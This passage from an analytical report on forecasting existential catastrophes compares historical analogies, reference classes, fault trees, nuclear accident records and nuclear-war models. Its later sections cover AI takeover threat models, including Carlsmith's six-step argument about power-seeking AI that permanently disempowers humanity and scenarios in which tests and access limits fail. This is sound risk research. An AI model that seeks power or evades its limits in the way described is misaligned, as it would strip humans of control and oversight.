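Such comparisons may influence leaders' decisions as well as help to sell them. Khong, who interviewed senior officials and read newly declassified documents, thinks that leaders use analogies to work out what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and whether an option will succeed. The way the United States escalated in Vietnam offers some support for this view. According to the Pentagon Papers, officials worried that the bombing and the troop deployments together might look like preparation for an invasion of the North. That worry fits the lesson from Korea, although in 1965 people had other reasons to fear a war with China.

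Ball had used the French defeat to argue against escalation. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, examined the comparison in a memo of 30 June, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (Bundy, 1965). He matched the two cases feature by feature:

| Feature | France in 1954 | United States in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To restore colonial rule | To help South Vietnam resist the communists, at its governments' request |
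| Own and allied troops | 470,000 | 320,000 |
| Opposing troops | 350,000 | Up to 194,000, plus North Vietnam's army of over 300,000 "in the background" |
| Fighting so far | Seven years, the last four with large conventional battles | Much smaller engagements |
| Opinion at home | The war was acutely unpopular and governments were unstable | 62% approved of the president's handling of the crisis |

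Bundy concluded that the similarities were superficial. His comparison was careful and most of its facts look reasonable, but he compared France at the end of its war to the United States near the beginning of its own. A government that has fought for seven years will usually have lost more public support than one just sending its first large units. France in about 1950 might have been a better match. His troop comparison also depended on leaving out North Vietnam's army. With it included, the American side was outnumbered by about three to two.

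Bundy even recognized in the memo that the French had lost because they lacked the will to continue. He wrote that they could have replaced their losses after Dien Bien Phu and fought on for months or years. American support for the war later fell too. The United States withdrew its troops in 1973, and the North won in 1975. Ball's analogy was therefore right about the outcome and roughly right about the mechanism, but it was a poor guide to the course of events. France agreed to a settlement within months of losing one battle, whereas the United States stayed for years and never suffered a comparable defeat.

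We can see this because we know how the war ended. In June 1965 the Korean analogy was defensible, and Korea was the more recent American experience. Ball's one success also doesn't show that his way of reasoning is reliable. Showing that would require many forecasts made before anyone knew the results.

### An experiment with structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether experts better predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts if they use analogies systematically. Green's earlier version, *Structured analogies in forecasting*, explains the procedure. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates how similar each one is to the conflict, and matches its outcome with one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the experts can't discard an inconvenient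 analogy at the end.

Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together made no difference to accuracy.

This is decent evidence that the procedure helps, although it covers only eight conflicts and even the structured forecasts were wrong more often than not. The 60% is harder to interpret because experts with direct experience of a similar conflict may know more about such conflicts, and so might have done well without analogies.

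It is also unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to existential catastrophes, because nobody has direct experience of anything very close to one. The experts were given a set of possible outcomes to match their analogies against. Someone forecasting how civilisation might end would have to draw up that set first, which is much of the task. The experiment also scored only whether experts predicted the right decision. An expert who predicted a strike because the last three similar disputes had ended in strikes got full marks, even if the workers walked out for a different reason.

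Green and Armstrong later applied the procedure to what they called "the global warming alarm movement". They searched the literature for analogies, asked experts with different views to nominate others, and screened the results against fixed criteria. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize attitudes toward the risks of global warming*. One danger is that the description of the target can determine much of the answer before any expert has nominated an analogy. Green and Armstrong defined their target as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming", and a search for past alarms will find cases that resemble one another in how people reacted, whereas a search for past changes in the atmosphere will find cases with similar physics.

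### Reference classes for advanced AI

Using a reference class avoids dependence on one striking case. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued persuasively that people forecast better from the record of similar cases than from the details of the case in front of them. But forecasters still have to decide which cases are similar.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, shows how much depends on this decision. He collected reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that exceeds human abilities across the board. Some of them give a probability that it would cause human extinction. Others give a figure for "takeover", the share of humanity's available resources that it would control. His averages for the first fifty years are:

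| Reference class | Past cases | Extinction | Range for extinction | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, bioweapons and others | 0.005% | 0–0.06% | – |
| Newly capable species | Humans, other primates, mammals introduced to islands | 6.7% | 0–67% | 6% |
| Inventions | Technologies that might have seemed threatening or transformative | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% | 14% |
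| Current AI systems | Reported accidents and the automation of work | 0.07% | 0–0.1% | 31% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | Almost 0–58.5% | – |
| Governments and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | – | – | 20% |

(For inventions, the takeover column gives the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which is a rather different quantity.)

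The average for newly capable species is more than 1,000 times the average for other extinction threats. Freitas-Groff gives these two classes the most weight, so the gap doesn't come from including an implausible class. Combining all the classes still gives very different results depending on the method. An ordinary weighted average gives about a 4% chance of extinction, while a geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very small probabilities, gives about 0.03%. He calls the exercise rough and says its results should be a starting point for further adjustment.

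Each row also requires its own choice of class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, this suggests that a newly intelligent species drives 50% of megafauna species to extinction. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows they have never caused an extinction. Averaging over all eight species of great ape lowers the estimate to 6.25%, and averaging over roughly 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%. The same fossil evidence therefore gives estimates that differ by a factor of about 450, depending on which species count as intelligent.

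The figures for inventions depend on a similar choice. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff starts from a standard neutral assumption about the unknown probability and updates it on the number of threatening inventions that people have survived. If there have been *n* of them, the estimate is:

*P*(extinction) = 1/(2*n* + 2)

If we group similar inventions together and count nine categories, the estimate is 5%. If we count the inventions separately and find 81, it falls to about 0.6%. These are close to the figures he got from his own two ways of counting. The number of extinctions is zero either way, so the result depends entirely on the starting assumption and on how finely someone divides up the history of technology.

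Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it, and they still end up arguing from intuition. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of estimates suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low number. The last point seems the strongest. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has to put a lot of weight on what humans did to other animals, and can then explain why that comparison is a good one.

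The classes are less useful for predicting a mechanism, though, because each one already contains a mechanism. Animals that lose out to a more capable species die from hunting, disease or loss of habitat. A defective car kills because somebody made a mistake in designing or building it. Governments and corporations mostly gain resources by absorbing people, not by killing them, which is why Freitas-Groff left the disappearance of minority languages out of his extinction estimates. A forecaster who picks a class also picks its mechanism, so the class isn't independent evidence for that mechanism.

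He considers the objection that disease, predation and over-harvesting may have nothing to do with how AI would cause harm. He answers that all three are examples of a species using an environment without regard to its neighbours, and that an AI system might do the same. This is fair, but it keeps the analogy relevant by making the mechanism very general. "Something powerful takes what others need" could also describe a conquering army or a large dam, so it gives little idea of what to guard.

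### Collapsed societies and extinct species

Historians can compare many societies and look for what their collapses have in common. Sabin Roman reviews this work in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). Some theories of collapse emphasise external causes, such as war or environmental disaster, while others emphasise internal ones, such as economic inequality. Roman argues that even when there is an external cause, we can't fully understand a collapse without understanding the internal changes that made the society vulnerable. He favours models of feedback loops between parts of a society, which researchers can use to generate and test hypotheses about past or future collapses.

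The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) gives the best-known internal theory. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, canals and laws. They tend to adopt the easiest and most useful solutions first, so each further addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a society uses most of its resources to maintain itself. A drought or invasion that it could once have survived then destroys it, or people find that they are better off without it.

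If Tainter is right, the trigger matters less than the stresses that built up before it. But his theory is hard to test. Nobody has a good measure of the benefits of an extra official in ancient Rome, and once a society has collapsed, it is easy to conclude that its complexity had stopped being worthwhile.

The Late Bronze Age collapse shows how hard it can be to find a single cause. Around 1200 BC the Hittite Empire, the Mycenaean palaces of Greece and the trading city of Ugarit all fell within a few decades. Archaeologists have blamed drought, famine, earthquakes, rebellion, the loss of trade and raiders known as the Sea Peoples. Luke Kemp and the archaeologist Eric Cline, in *Systemic Risk and Resilience* (2022), treat the collapse as a failure of a connected system instead of looking for one cause. The states of the region relied on each other for goods such as copper and tin, so trouble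 in one could weaken the rest. Egypt survived, though it lost much of its power abroad.

Egypt is an important case because comparisons of this kind easily go wrong in the choice of what to compare. A list of collapsed societies will contain many that suffered droughts, but this proves little unless we also know how many societies suffered droughts and survived, and historians write fewer books about those. It is also unclear whether to count the Bronze Age collapse as one case, since the states fell together, or as half a dozen.

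Comparing ancient societies with the modern world is harder still. When the Mycenaean palaces burned, writing disappeared from Greece for centuries, but people kept farming, and other literate societies survived elsewhere. A worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours. But the modern world also has far more knowledge, wealth and transport than any Bronze Age kingdom. The first difference makes it more vulnerable and the second makes it more resilient, and the historical cases can't show which effect is larger. Tainter also studies the loss of complexity, which is a less severe outcome than human extinction.

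Extinct species are the only precedents for extinction itself. Freitas-Groff reports that species now die out at roughly 100 to 1,000 times the background rate, and that humans appear to be the only species whose arrival has caused extinctions on such a scale. He mentions two possible exceptions from much earlier: cyanobacteria, which may have helped to freeze the whole Earth, and the first burrowing worms, which may have wiped out many of the soft-bodied creatures that lived before them. In both cases, any harm was a side effect of an organism doing something new.

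Birds on islands provide better evidence about mechanism than any of these. Freitas-Groff uses an estimate that each species of predatory mammal introduced to an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters don't raise it. Researchers can compare many islands that received different mammals, and the difference suggests that the predators were killing the birds, rather than that any new mammal would have wiped them out. We can't make a similar comparison for civilisations, because there is only one modern world economy and no others that had different pandemics.

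Even a well-established mechanism may not transfer to humans. An island bird lives in one small place and may never have encountered rats, whereas humans live on every continent, number about 8 billion and can notice that something is killing them. The megafauna also lived on several continents, but large animals reproduce slowly and could not organise a defence. The record of extinctions shows that a new and more capable competitor can eliminate a species without intending to, but it is weaker evidence of how this would happen to humans.

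### Mechanisms and sequences

Analogies may predict mechanisms better than sequences of events. The French defeat in Vietnam, for example, was a fair guide to why the United States would leave but not to how or when. The comparison between AI and the arrival of humans has the same limit. The extinctions of megafauna were spread over about 36,000 years, which does not directly indicate what an AI system would do in fifty, so Freitas-Groff had to add an assumption about speed. The human precedent would imply no extinctions in the first fifty years if AI changed the world at the pace of a biological species, but the full effect within that time if the pace depended on the amount of computation. He gives the two possibilities equal weight, so the timing comes from this judgement rather than from the fossil record.

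There is also a reason to expect sequences to be harder to predict. Green and Armstrong explain that parties in a conflict "often act and react many times" and change as they interact (quoted in *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, by INFORMS, a professional association for operations research). Each reaction is another chance for the conflict to depart from the precedent. A war that resembles an earlier one for its first three moves may look nothing like it by the tenth, even if both end because the sides are exhausted.

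But the evidence is thin, because no experiment seems to have tested the claim directly. People also remember the Vietnam case partly because the analogy worked. And in 1965 the three analogies implied three different mechanisms: an aggressor that would go further if nobody stopped it, a limited war that could save the South, and a slow loss of political will. Johnson couldn't tell from history which one to believe. Analogies are probably more useful for listing possible mechanisms than for choosing among them.

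A mechanism can also determine part of the order of events. In the imaginary pandemic of 2045, water workers had to fall ill or stay at home before their absence could stop the pumps, and food supplies had to fail before famine could follow. Anyone who foresaw the mechanism could have worked out this part of the order without further information.

### Whether novelty defeats the method

These predictions assume that past cases are relevant, but the catastrophes that matter most here would be new. Any precedent will resemble them only in part and may lack the feature that makes them existential. Freitas-Groff makes this point about his own class of extinction threats. It is hard to kill every human by accident, so we may learn little from asteroids and exploding stars about a system that pursues goals.

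People tend to look for precedents even when a situation seems unprecedented to them. *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* (2009) examines the Carter administration's decisions after Iranians took American diplomats hostage in 1979, and proposes that analogies may play a crucial role in such situations. This doesn't show that the analogies are good, but it suggests that people who don't draw a careful analogy will often rely on a careless one that nobody has written down or checked.

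A precedent helps to show what is new. An analyst can list the differences between the old case and the new one, then ask whether each difference would keep the same causes from producing the same result. Bundy listed the differences but skipped the second step. He noted in his memo that the French parliament never allowed the army to send conscripts to Indochina, and he took this as a sign of France's half-hearted commitment. The United States did send conscripts. If the danger was that the public would turn against a long war, this difference made the American position worse.

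The same exercise works for a future pandemic. In 1918 influenza kept many people away from work. Cities now depend more on electricity and long supply chains, so the same level of absence might do more damage. But we now have vaccines and can work from home, which should help. An engineered virus could appear in several cities at once, which would give governments less warning. Listing these differences doesn't give a probability, but it is more useful than calling the next pandemic unprecedented, because researchers can investigate each one.

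The parts of a new catastrophe are often less novel than the whole. Laboratories have lost control of viruses, power grids have failed, and governments have fallen after famines, although these events have never combined to end civilisation. An analyst can look for a precedent for each step of a possible catastrophe, as some studies of AI risk do, but the precedents would be little help in estimating how likely one step is to lead to the next.

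A historical comparison can reveal only the differences that somebody thinks to look for. A military historian in 1930 who compared a future world war with the last one could have listed better aircraft, faster tanks and new kinds of gas, but would have had no reason to include radioactive fallout.

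## Models that map a catastrophe step by step

Engineers who design reactors and rockets need to know how a machine might fail before it does. They draw the possible failures as a diagram and use it to calculate the probability of failure.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the events that could cause it. An event tree starts from a single event and works forwards, branching wherever something could go well or badly.

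Suppose that an engineer in the imaginary pandemic of 2045 wants to know the chance that a city's water pumps will stop. They stop if the power grid and the backup generator both fail, or if too many operators stay at home. The engineer thinks that the grid has a 10% chance of failing, the generator has a 5% chance of failing when needed, and absence has a 2% chance of stopping the pumps. Where two things must both go wrong, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, so the combined power failure has a probability of 10% × 5% = 0.5%. Where either of two things is enough, the engineer works out the chance that neither happens and subtracts it from one:

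*P*(pumps stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 2.5%

With small numbers like these, simply adding 0.5% and 2% gives nearly the same answer.

The smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the outcome are its "minimal cut sets", a term explained in the software company PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*. This tree has two: the grid together with the generator, and the operators alone. The operators account for about four-fifths of the risk, so the city should probably train spare operators before it buys a second generator.

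An event tree can then show what could happen after the pumps stop. If repair crews have a 20% chance of failing to restart them within three days, and water tankers then have a 10% chance of not arriving, the chance that the city runs out of water is 2.5% × 20% × 10%, or 0.05%. Other branches end in shorter interruptions, so the tree gives a probability for each outcome.

The 5% for the generator should be the chance that it fails *given that the grid has already failed*. If the grid failed because its workers were ill, there may be nobody to refuel the generator either, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The right figure might then be 50%, which would raise the chance that the pumps stop from 2.5% to about 7% without changing the structure of the diagram.

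### The record of nuclear power

Nuclear power is a good test of these methods because engineers published detailed predictions decades ago and reactors have since had serious accidents. The first major predictions came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). At the time, American regulators worried most about a sudden break in one of a reactor's largest cooling pipes. The study concluded that small leaks, ordinary equipment faults and operator errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown.

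The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that critics fiercely attacked the study for unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data and flawed calculations, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979. But not all the critics rejected the study's method. The Commission's own handbook on fault trees cites a review group that wanted engineers to use fault and event trees more widely.

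On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote that it began with "an extremely small and unimportant malfunction" (Kemeny, 1979, *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*). The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

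This was a small leak made much worse by operator error, so the 1975 study had the mechanism broadly right, though it did not predict the plant or the date. We should be careful about how much credit to give it, because a study that describes many accident sequences has a good chance of including something like the next accident. The match is more impressive because the study singled out small leaks when regulators were mostly worried about large ones. But the warning made little difference at the time. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) dates the nuclear industry's use of these risk assessments to after the accident.

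Step-by-step models can also underestimate risk when one event can cause several failures. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. An analyst who treats the generators' failures as independent will multiply several small probabilities and wrongly conclude that losing all the generators is extremely unlikely.

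Engineers already knew about common causes, and the 1975 study had a whole appendix on them, but they left other important things out of the diagram. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) explains that safety assessments usually model a single reactor in an ideal environment, as if the plant were closed off from its surroundings. This works poorly when an earthquake or flood affects a large area, damages several reactors at once and hinders the emergency response. The assessments also leave out sabotage and spent-fuel pools, and assume that the plant has a good safety culture.

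### Predicted and recorded losses

Sornette and colleagues compared the predictions with the record. Engineers had calculated that a typical reactor had between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. The world's reactors had run for a combined 10,000 to 15,000 years, so even the higher figure implies about one such accident. There had been three, or five if the three meltdowns at Fukushima are counted separately. The predictions also implied about 0.1 accidents with large releases of radioactivity, and there had been two to four.

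These numbers are too small for firm conclusions, so Sornette and colleagues also looked at 99 less extreme incidents from 1952 to 2009, each of which killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They found that losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as predicted. The recorded losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 and no visible upper limit, whereas almost none of the predicted losses exceed $1 billion.

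The comparison is not entirely fair, because the predicted curve comes mostly from 1970s studies of power reactors, while the incidents come from many kinds of nuclear facility around the world. Chernobyl's reactor also had a very different design from the light-water reactors that the predicted frequencies describe. Sornette and colleagues warn that the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. The hundredfold gap could therefore be considerably too large, but the counts of meltdowns and releases also suggest that accidents are more frequent than predicted.

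They offer a simple explanation for the gap. Suppose that an accident at any level of severity has a probability *β* of getting worse, and that each new level adds *Λ* times as much damage as the level before. If *Λ* is greater than 1, large losses follow a power law with the exponent:

*μ* = |ln *β*| / ln *Λ*

The predicted losses fit a *β* of about 0.90 and a *Λ* of about 1.05, while the recorded losses fit 0.95 and 1.10. These small differences lower the exponent from about 2.2 to about 0.5, somewhat below the directly measured 0.7. Losses ten times as large are about 140 times as rare with the first exponent, but only about 3.5 times as rare with the second. The chance that an accident gets worse fifty times in a row is 0.5% if *β* is 0.90 and nearly 8% if it is 0.95.

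This model is deliberately crude, and real accidents don't get worse in equal steps. But it shows why a diagram with roughly the right steps can still badly underestimate the largest accidents. An engineer who has seen a few dozen minor incidents could hardly tell 90% from 95%.

### Routes to nuclear war

The only nuclear war so far was the Second World War, which would give a rate of one in 72 years as of 2018. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, reject this figure because the United States invented the bomb during that war and no other country could retaliate with one. They prefer to model how a war would start, and describe an earlier model by Martin Hellman of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962:

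| Step | Hellman's figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a crisis | 0.06 a year | Three past events |
| It becomes a crisis like the one over Cuba | 0.33 | The historical record |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1–0.5 | No past cases |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 0.1–0.5 | No past cases |

Multiplying the steps gives between about 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or between 2% and 39% over a century if the rate stays constant. All of this range comes from the last two steps, for which there is no record. The first two multiply to 0.02, or one crisis in fifty years, the same as we would get by counting crises like the one over Cuba. Splitting this figure in two adds no evidence about the frequency, but it shows another point at which someone could intervene. Baum and colleagues add that Hellman should arguably have given ranges for the first two steps as well,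 because with slightly different luck there could have been one such event or five.

Their own model has 14 routes to nuclear war. In six of them, a state knows that it isn't under nuclear attack but decides to strike first. It might be fighting a war directly, supporting one side in somebody else's war, or facing a crisis without a war, and any of these could escalate on purpose or by accident. In the other eight, a state retaliates because it wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. A weapon might have exploded by accident at home or abroad, rogue officers or thieves might have detonated one, or terrorists might have built and detonated their own. The mistaken belief could also come from a military exercise, a harmless event such as a scientific rocket launch, a human error or a technical fault.

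In symbols, the rate of nuclear war is:

*λ*(war) = *λ*(threat) × *P*(strike after a threat) + *λ*(false belief) × *P*(strike after a false belief)

where each *λ* is a number of events a year. International tension can raise all four numbers on the right. A period of tension that doubled each of them would quadruple the risk, so it can act as a common cause, much as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

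Baum and colleagues think the 14 routes may cover every way a nuclear war could start. This is plausible, but mainly because the routes are so broad. For example, "a technical fault causes a false alarm" includes faults nobody has imagined, so it gives an engineer little idea of which component to check. A more detailed list would be more useful to the engineer, but it would almost certainly be incomplete.

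"A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War" gives no probabilities, on the grounds that estimating them would require considerable guesswork. It lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but historians disagree about how close many of them came. In some accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer stopped him. In others, the submarine never came close to firing it.

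The model also leaves out the war's severity, so it stops when the war begins. In the terms of Baum's earlier formula for existential catastrophe, it covers the initial event but not the chance that the event crosses the threshold. That second part is at least as controversial as the first. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) denies that nuclear war is an existential risk, but stresses that its consequences are highly uncertain and that nuclear winter might kill more people than the explosions and fallout.

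### Pathways for advanced AI

Step-by-step models of AI risk have even less history to draw on. The best known is by Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
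| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five claims would raise it to about 12%, so modest disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the total. Carlsmith's low and high estimates were about 1% and about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

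A common worry about such arguments is that dividing anything into enough steps makes it look unlikely, because people are reluctant to give any one step a probability close to 100%. Carlsmith tried restating the argument in three steps and again got about 5%. He doubted this was much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Most of the claims are reasons to expect a catastrophe rather than events in one. Nearly everything this report has called a pathway falls under the fifth claim, which covers what happens between the first serious damage and the permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith also excludes routes that don't centre on AI systems seeking power, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

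Other researchers have divided the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats it as a separate precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in Analytica, a program for building visual models. Its summary of the route to catastrophe distinguishes the damage AI systems could do from people's failure to respond well enough, which is helpful because each would need different measures.

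Users of the Analytica version can enter their own probabilities or use those of expert reviewers, whose median result was 9.15%. Some reviewers gave no figure for certain steps because they were reluctant to accept the division into steps. The model also lets users combine the result with arguments from reference classes and analogies, using a method its developers call simplistic. Users choose how much weight to give each kind of argument, and these weights can determine much of the answer.

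The developers expect the main benefit to be a clearer view of where people disagree. They mention a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off California, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. That is encouraging, although those organisations could inspect the platforms they were arguing about, which is not possible with a future catastrophe.

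*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes events more concretely. It traces one example pathway for each of six risks and matches each risk with a historical precedent:

| Risk | Example pathway | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Someone uses an AI design tool to make and release a pathogen | The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people |
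| Cyberattack | Someone uses AI to attack infrastructure or supply chains | Stuxnet, which reportedly wrecked 1,000 Iranian centrifuges |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent system makes bioweapons and drones | The Chilean coup of 1973 |
| Gradual loss of control | AI replaces workers, who can then no longer afford basic needs | The "flash crash" in American share prices in 2010 |
| Environmental damage | Data centres increase the use of carbon-intensive energy | Damage to the ozone layer by industrial chemicals |
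| Geopolitical conflict | A race to develop AI raises tensions and leads to war | The proxy wars of the Cold War |

The precedents support the early steps much better than the late ones. The anthrax letters show that a single skilled person can make and send a biological weapon, but not that such a person could kill millions. The 2010 stock market crash and the damage to the ozone layer are precedents for recovery as much as for disaster, because share prices rebounded in less than half an hour and governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible for the ozone damage.

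The paper acknowledges that its pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. It notes that people who worry about such a takeover usually argue that it would be the default result of building a superintelligent system, without spelling out the physical steps. The paper gives only one scenario for each risk, assigns no probabilities, and doesn't claim that its six risks are a complete list.

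Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, focus on what would have to fail for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. In their main example, an AI system doesn't do what its designers intended, tests miss the danger or nobody acts on the results, limits on the system's access fail, governance fails, people can't stop the damage in time, and society can't preserve or rebuild what it needs. They insist that each step requires its own evidence. Evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster doesn't show that nobody would survive it or that the survivors could never recover.

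They also separate existential outcomes that follow a worldwide catastrophe from those that don't:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*E* | *C*) + *P*(*E* and no *C*)

Here *E* is an existential outcome and *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused at least partly by AI. The last term, which is easy to overlook, includes a future without any disaster in which people gradually hand over their decisions to AI systems and permanently lose the ability to take them back. A tree that starts with an explosion, an outbreak or an attack would leave this future out.

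Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers and avoid describing how anyone would cause mass harm, which is sensible but leaves the last steps vague. They warn that several safeguards could fail together because they share infrastructure, institutions or mistaken assumptions. This could greatly increase the risk. If six safeguards each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all six would fail would be one in a million. If there were also a 1% chance of some mistake that disabled all six, the chance would rise to about 1%, or 10,000 times higher.

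### When the model itself is wrong

All of these calculations assume that somebody drew the right diagram. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that nobody did. Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound. Then:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

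A report normally gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the reported risk, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw.

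If the catastrophe in this example did occur, it would almost certainly be because the report was wrong, quite possibly about the pathway. So although a very low estimate may be reassuring, the pathway the report describes is unlikely to be the one to worry about.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on getting the dose right. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes.

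"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into those of theory, model and calculation. To predict an asteroid's path, for example, astronomers need an adequate theory of gravity, a model that includes the right planets, and correct arithmetic. At Fukushima, the theory of how reactors heat up was fine, but the models left out a flood affecting every generator. For pandemics or AI, even the theory is in doubt.

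The correction matters most for extremely low estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing particle accelerators spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if his argument had only a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, and a disaster had only a one in a trillion chance of following if it was, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻²⁴, which is still negligible but ten thousand trillion times the number he gave.

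The weak point of the formula is *P*(*X* | not *A*), because it's hard to say how dangerous a flaw would be without knowing what it is. If we change this number from one in a thousand to one in a million in the first example, the total falls to about two in a billion. The formula is better at showing that we can't take a tiny estimate at face value than at producing a replacement. A second argument can help, but only if it doesn't share the flaws of the first. If two independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million.

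Correcting a larger estimate for the chance that its argument is flawed could raise or lower it. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's argument is badly flawed, and the risk from the route he describes would then be 1%, the overall estimate falls from 5% to 3.8%. If the risk would instead be 20%, the estimate rises to 9.5%. Someone who finds his argument too speculative therefore still needs their own estimate of the risk without it.

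### Whether an incomplete list helps

Leaving out pathways makes an estimate of total risk too low, unless other errors compensate, but the weak points the model does identify are still real. The 1975 study correctly identified small leaks as a danger, even if it missed things about floods and made errors in its arithmetic. Sornette and colleagues report that nuclear engineers don't expect their assessments to represent the true total risk, and use them mainly to discuss safety and choose improvements.

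An incomplete list of pathways is most useful when many of them share a step. All eight of the mistaken routes to nuclear war pass through a decision to retaliate, so giving leaders more time to check whether an attack is real would reduce the risk from each of them, and from causes of false alarms that nobody has listed. Similarly, a water pump that could run without the grid or the plant's own generators would have helped at Fukushima whatever had cut off the power. A measure near the start of one pathway, such as making a particular warning computer more reliable, protects only against that pathway.

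The models of AI risk are vaguest near the end, where the pathways would meet. They are more helpful about early steps, such as testing systems and limiting their access. Blocking a pathway is also less effective against an opponent who might choose another, such as a terrorist or a capable AI system. A list of pathways for deliberate attacks therefore needs to be more complete than one for accidents, such as a valve failure.

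People can also misuse a list by treating it as a substitute for estimating how serious each weakness is. NASA once calculated that a mission had an unacceptably low chance of success. The result discouraged it from making more such calculations, and it relied on qualitative methods until after the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986. An alarming result was a poor reason to stop calculating, though better numbers might not have saved the shuttle.

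Keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch at short notice may deter a deliberate attack, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. Baum and colleagues note that the best level of alert depends on which of these dangers is greater. Their model identifies this conflict, but a government would need at least rough probabilities to resolve it.

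## How interacting risks limit prediction

A fault tree works best on a machine whose parts affect one another in known ways. Arnscheidt and colleagues call such systems "complicated" and give the example of a jet engine, which an engineer can largely understand from its components. They call systems such as economies and ecosystems "complex", because the behaviour of the whole depends on how the parts react to one another. Almost every route to an existential catastrophe involves a complex system, because the world's economy, governments and food supply would help determine how many people survived the initial damage.

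### How small changes become large ones

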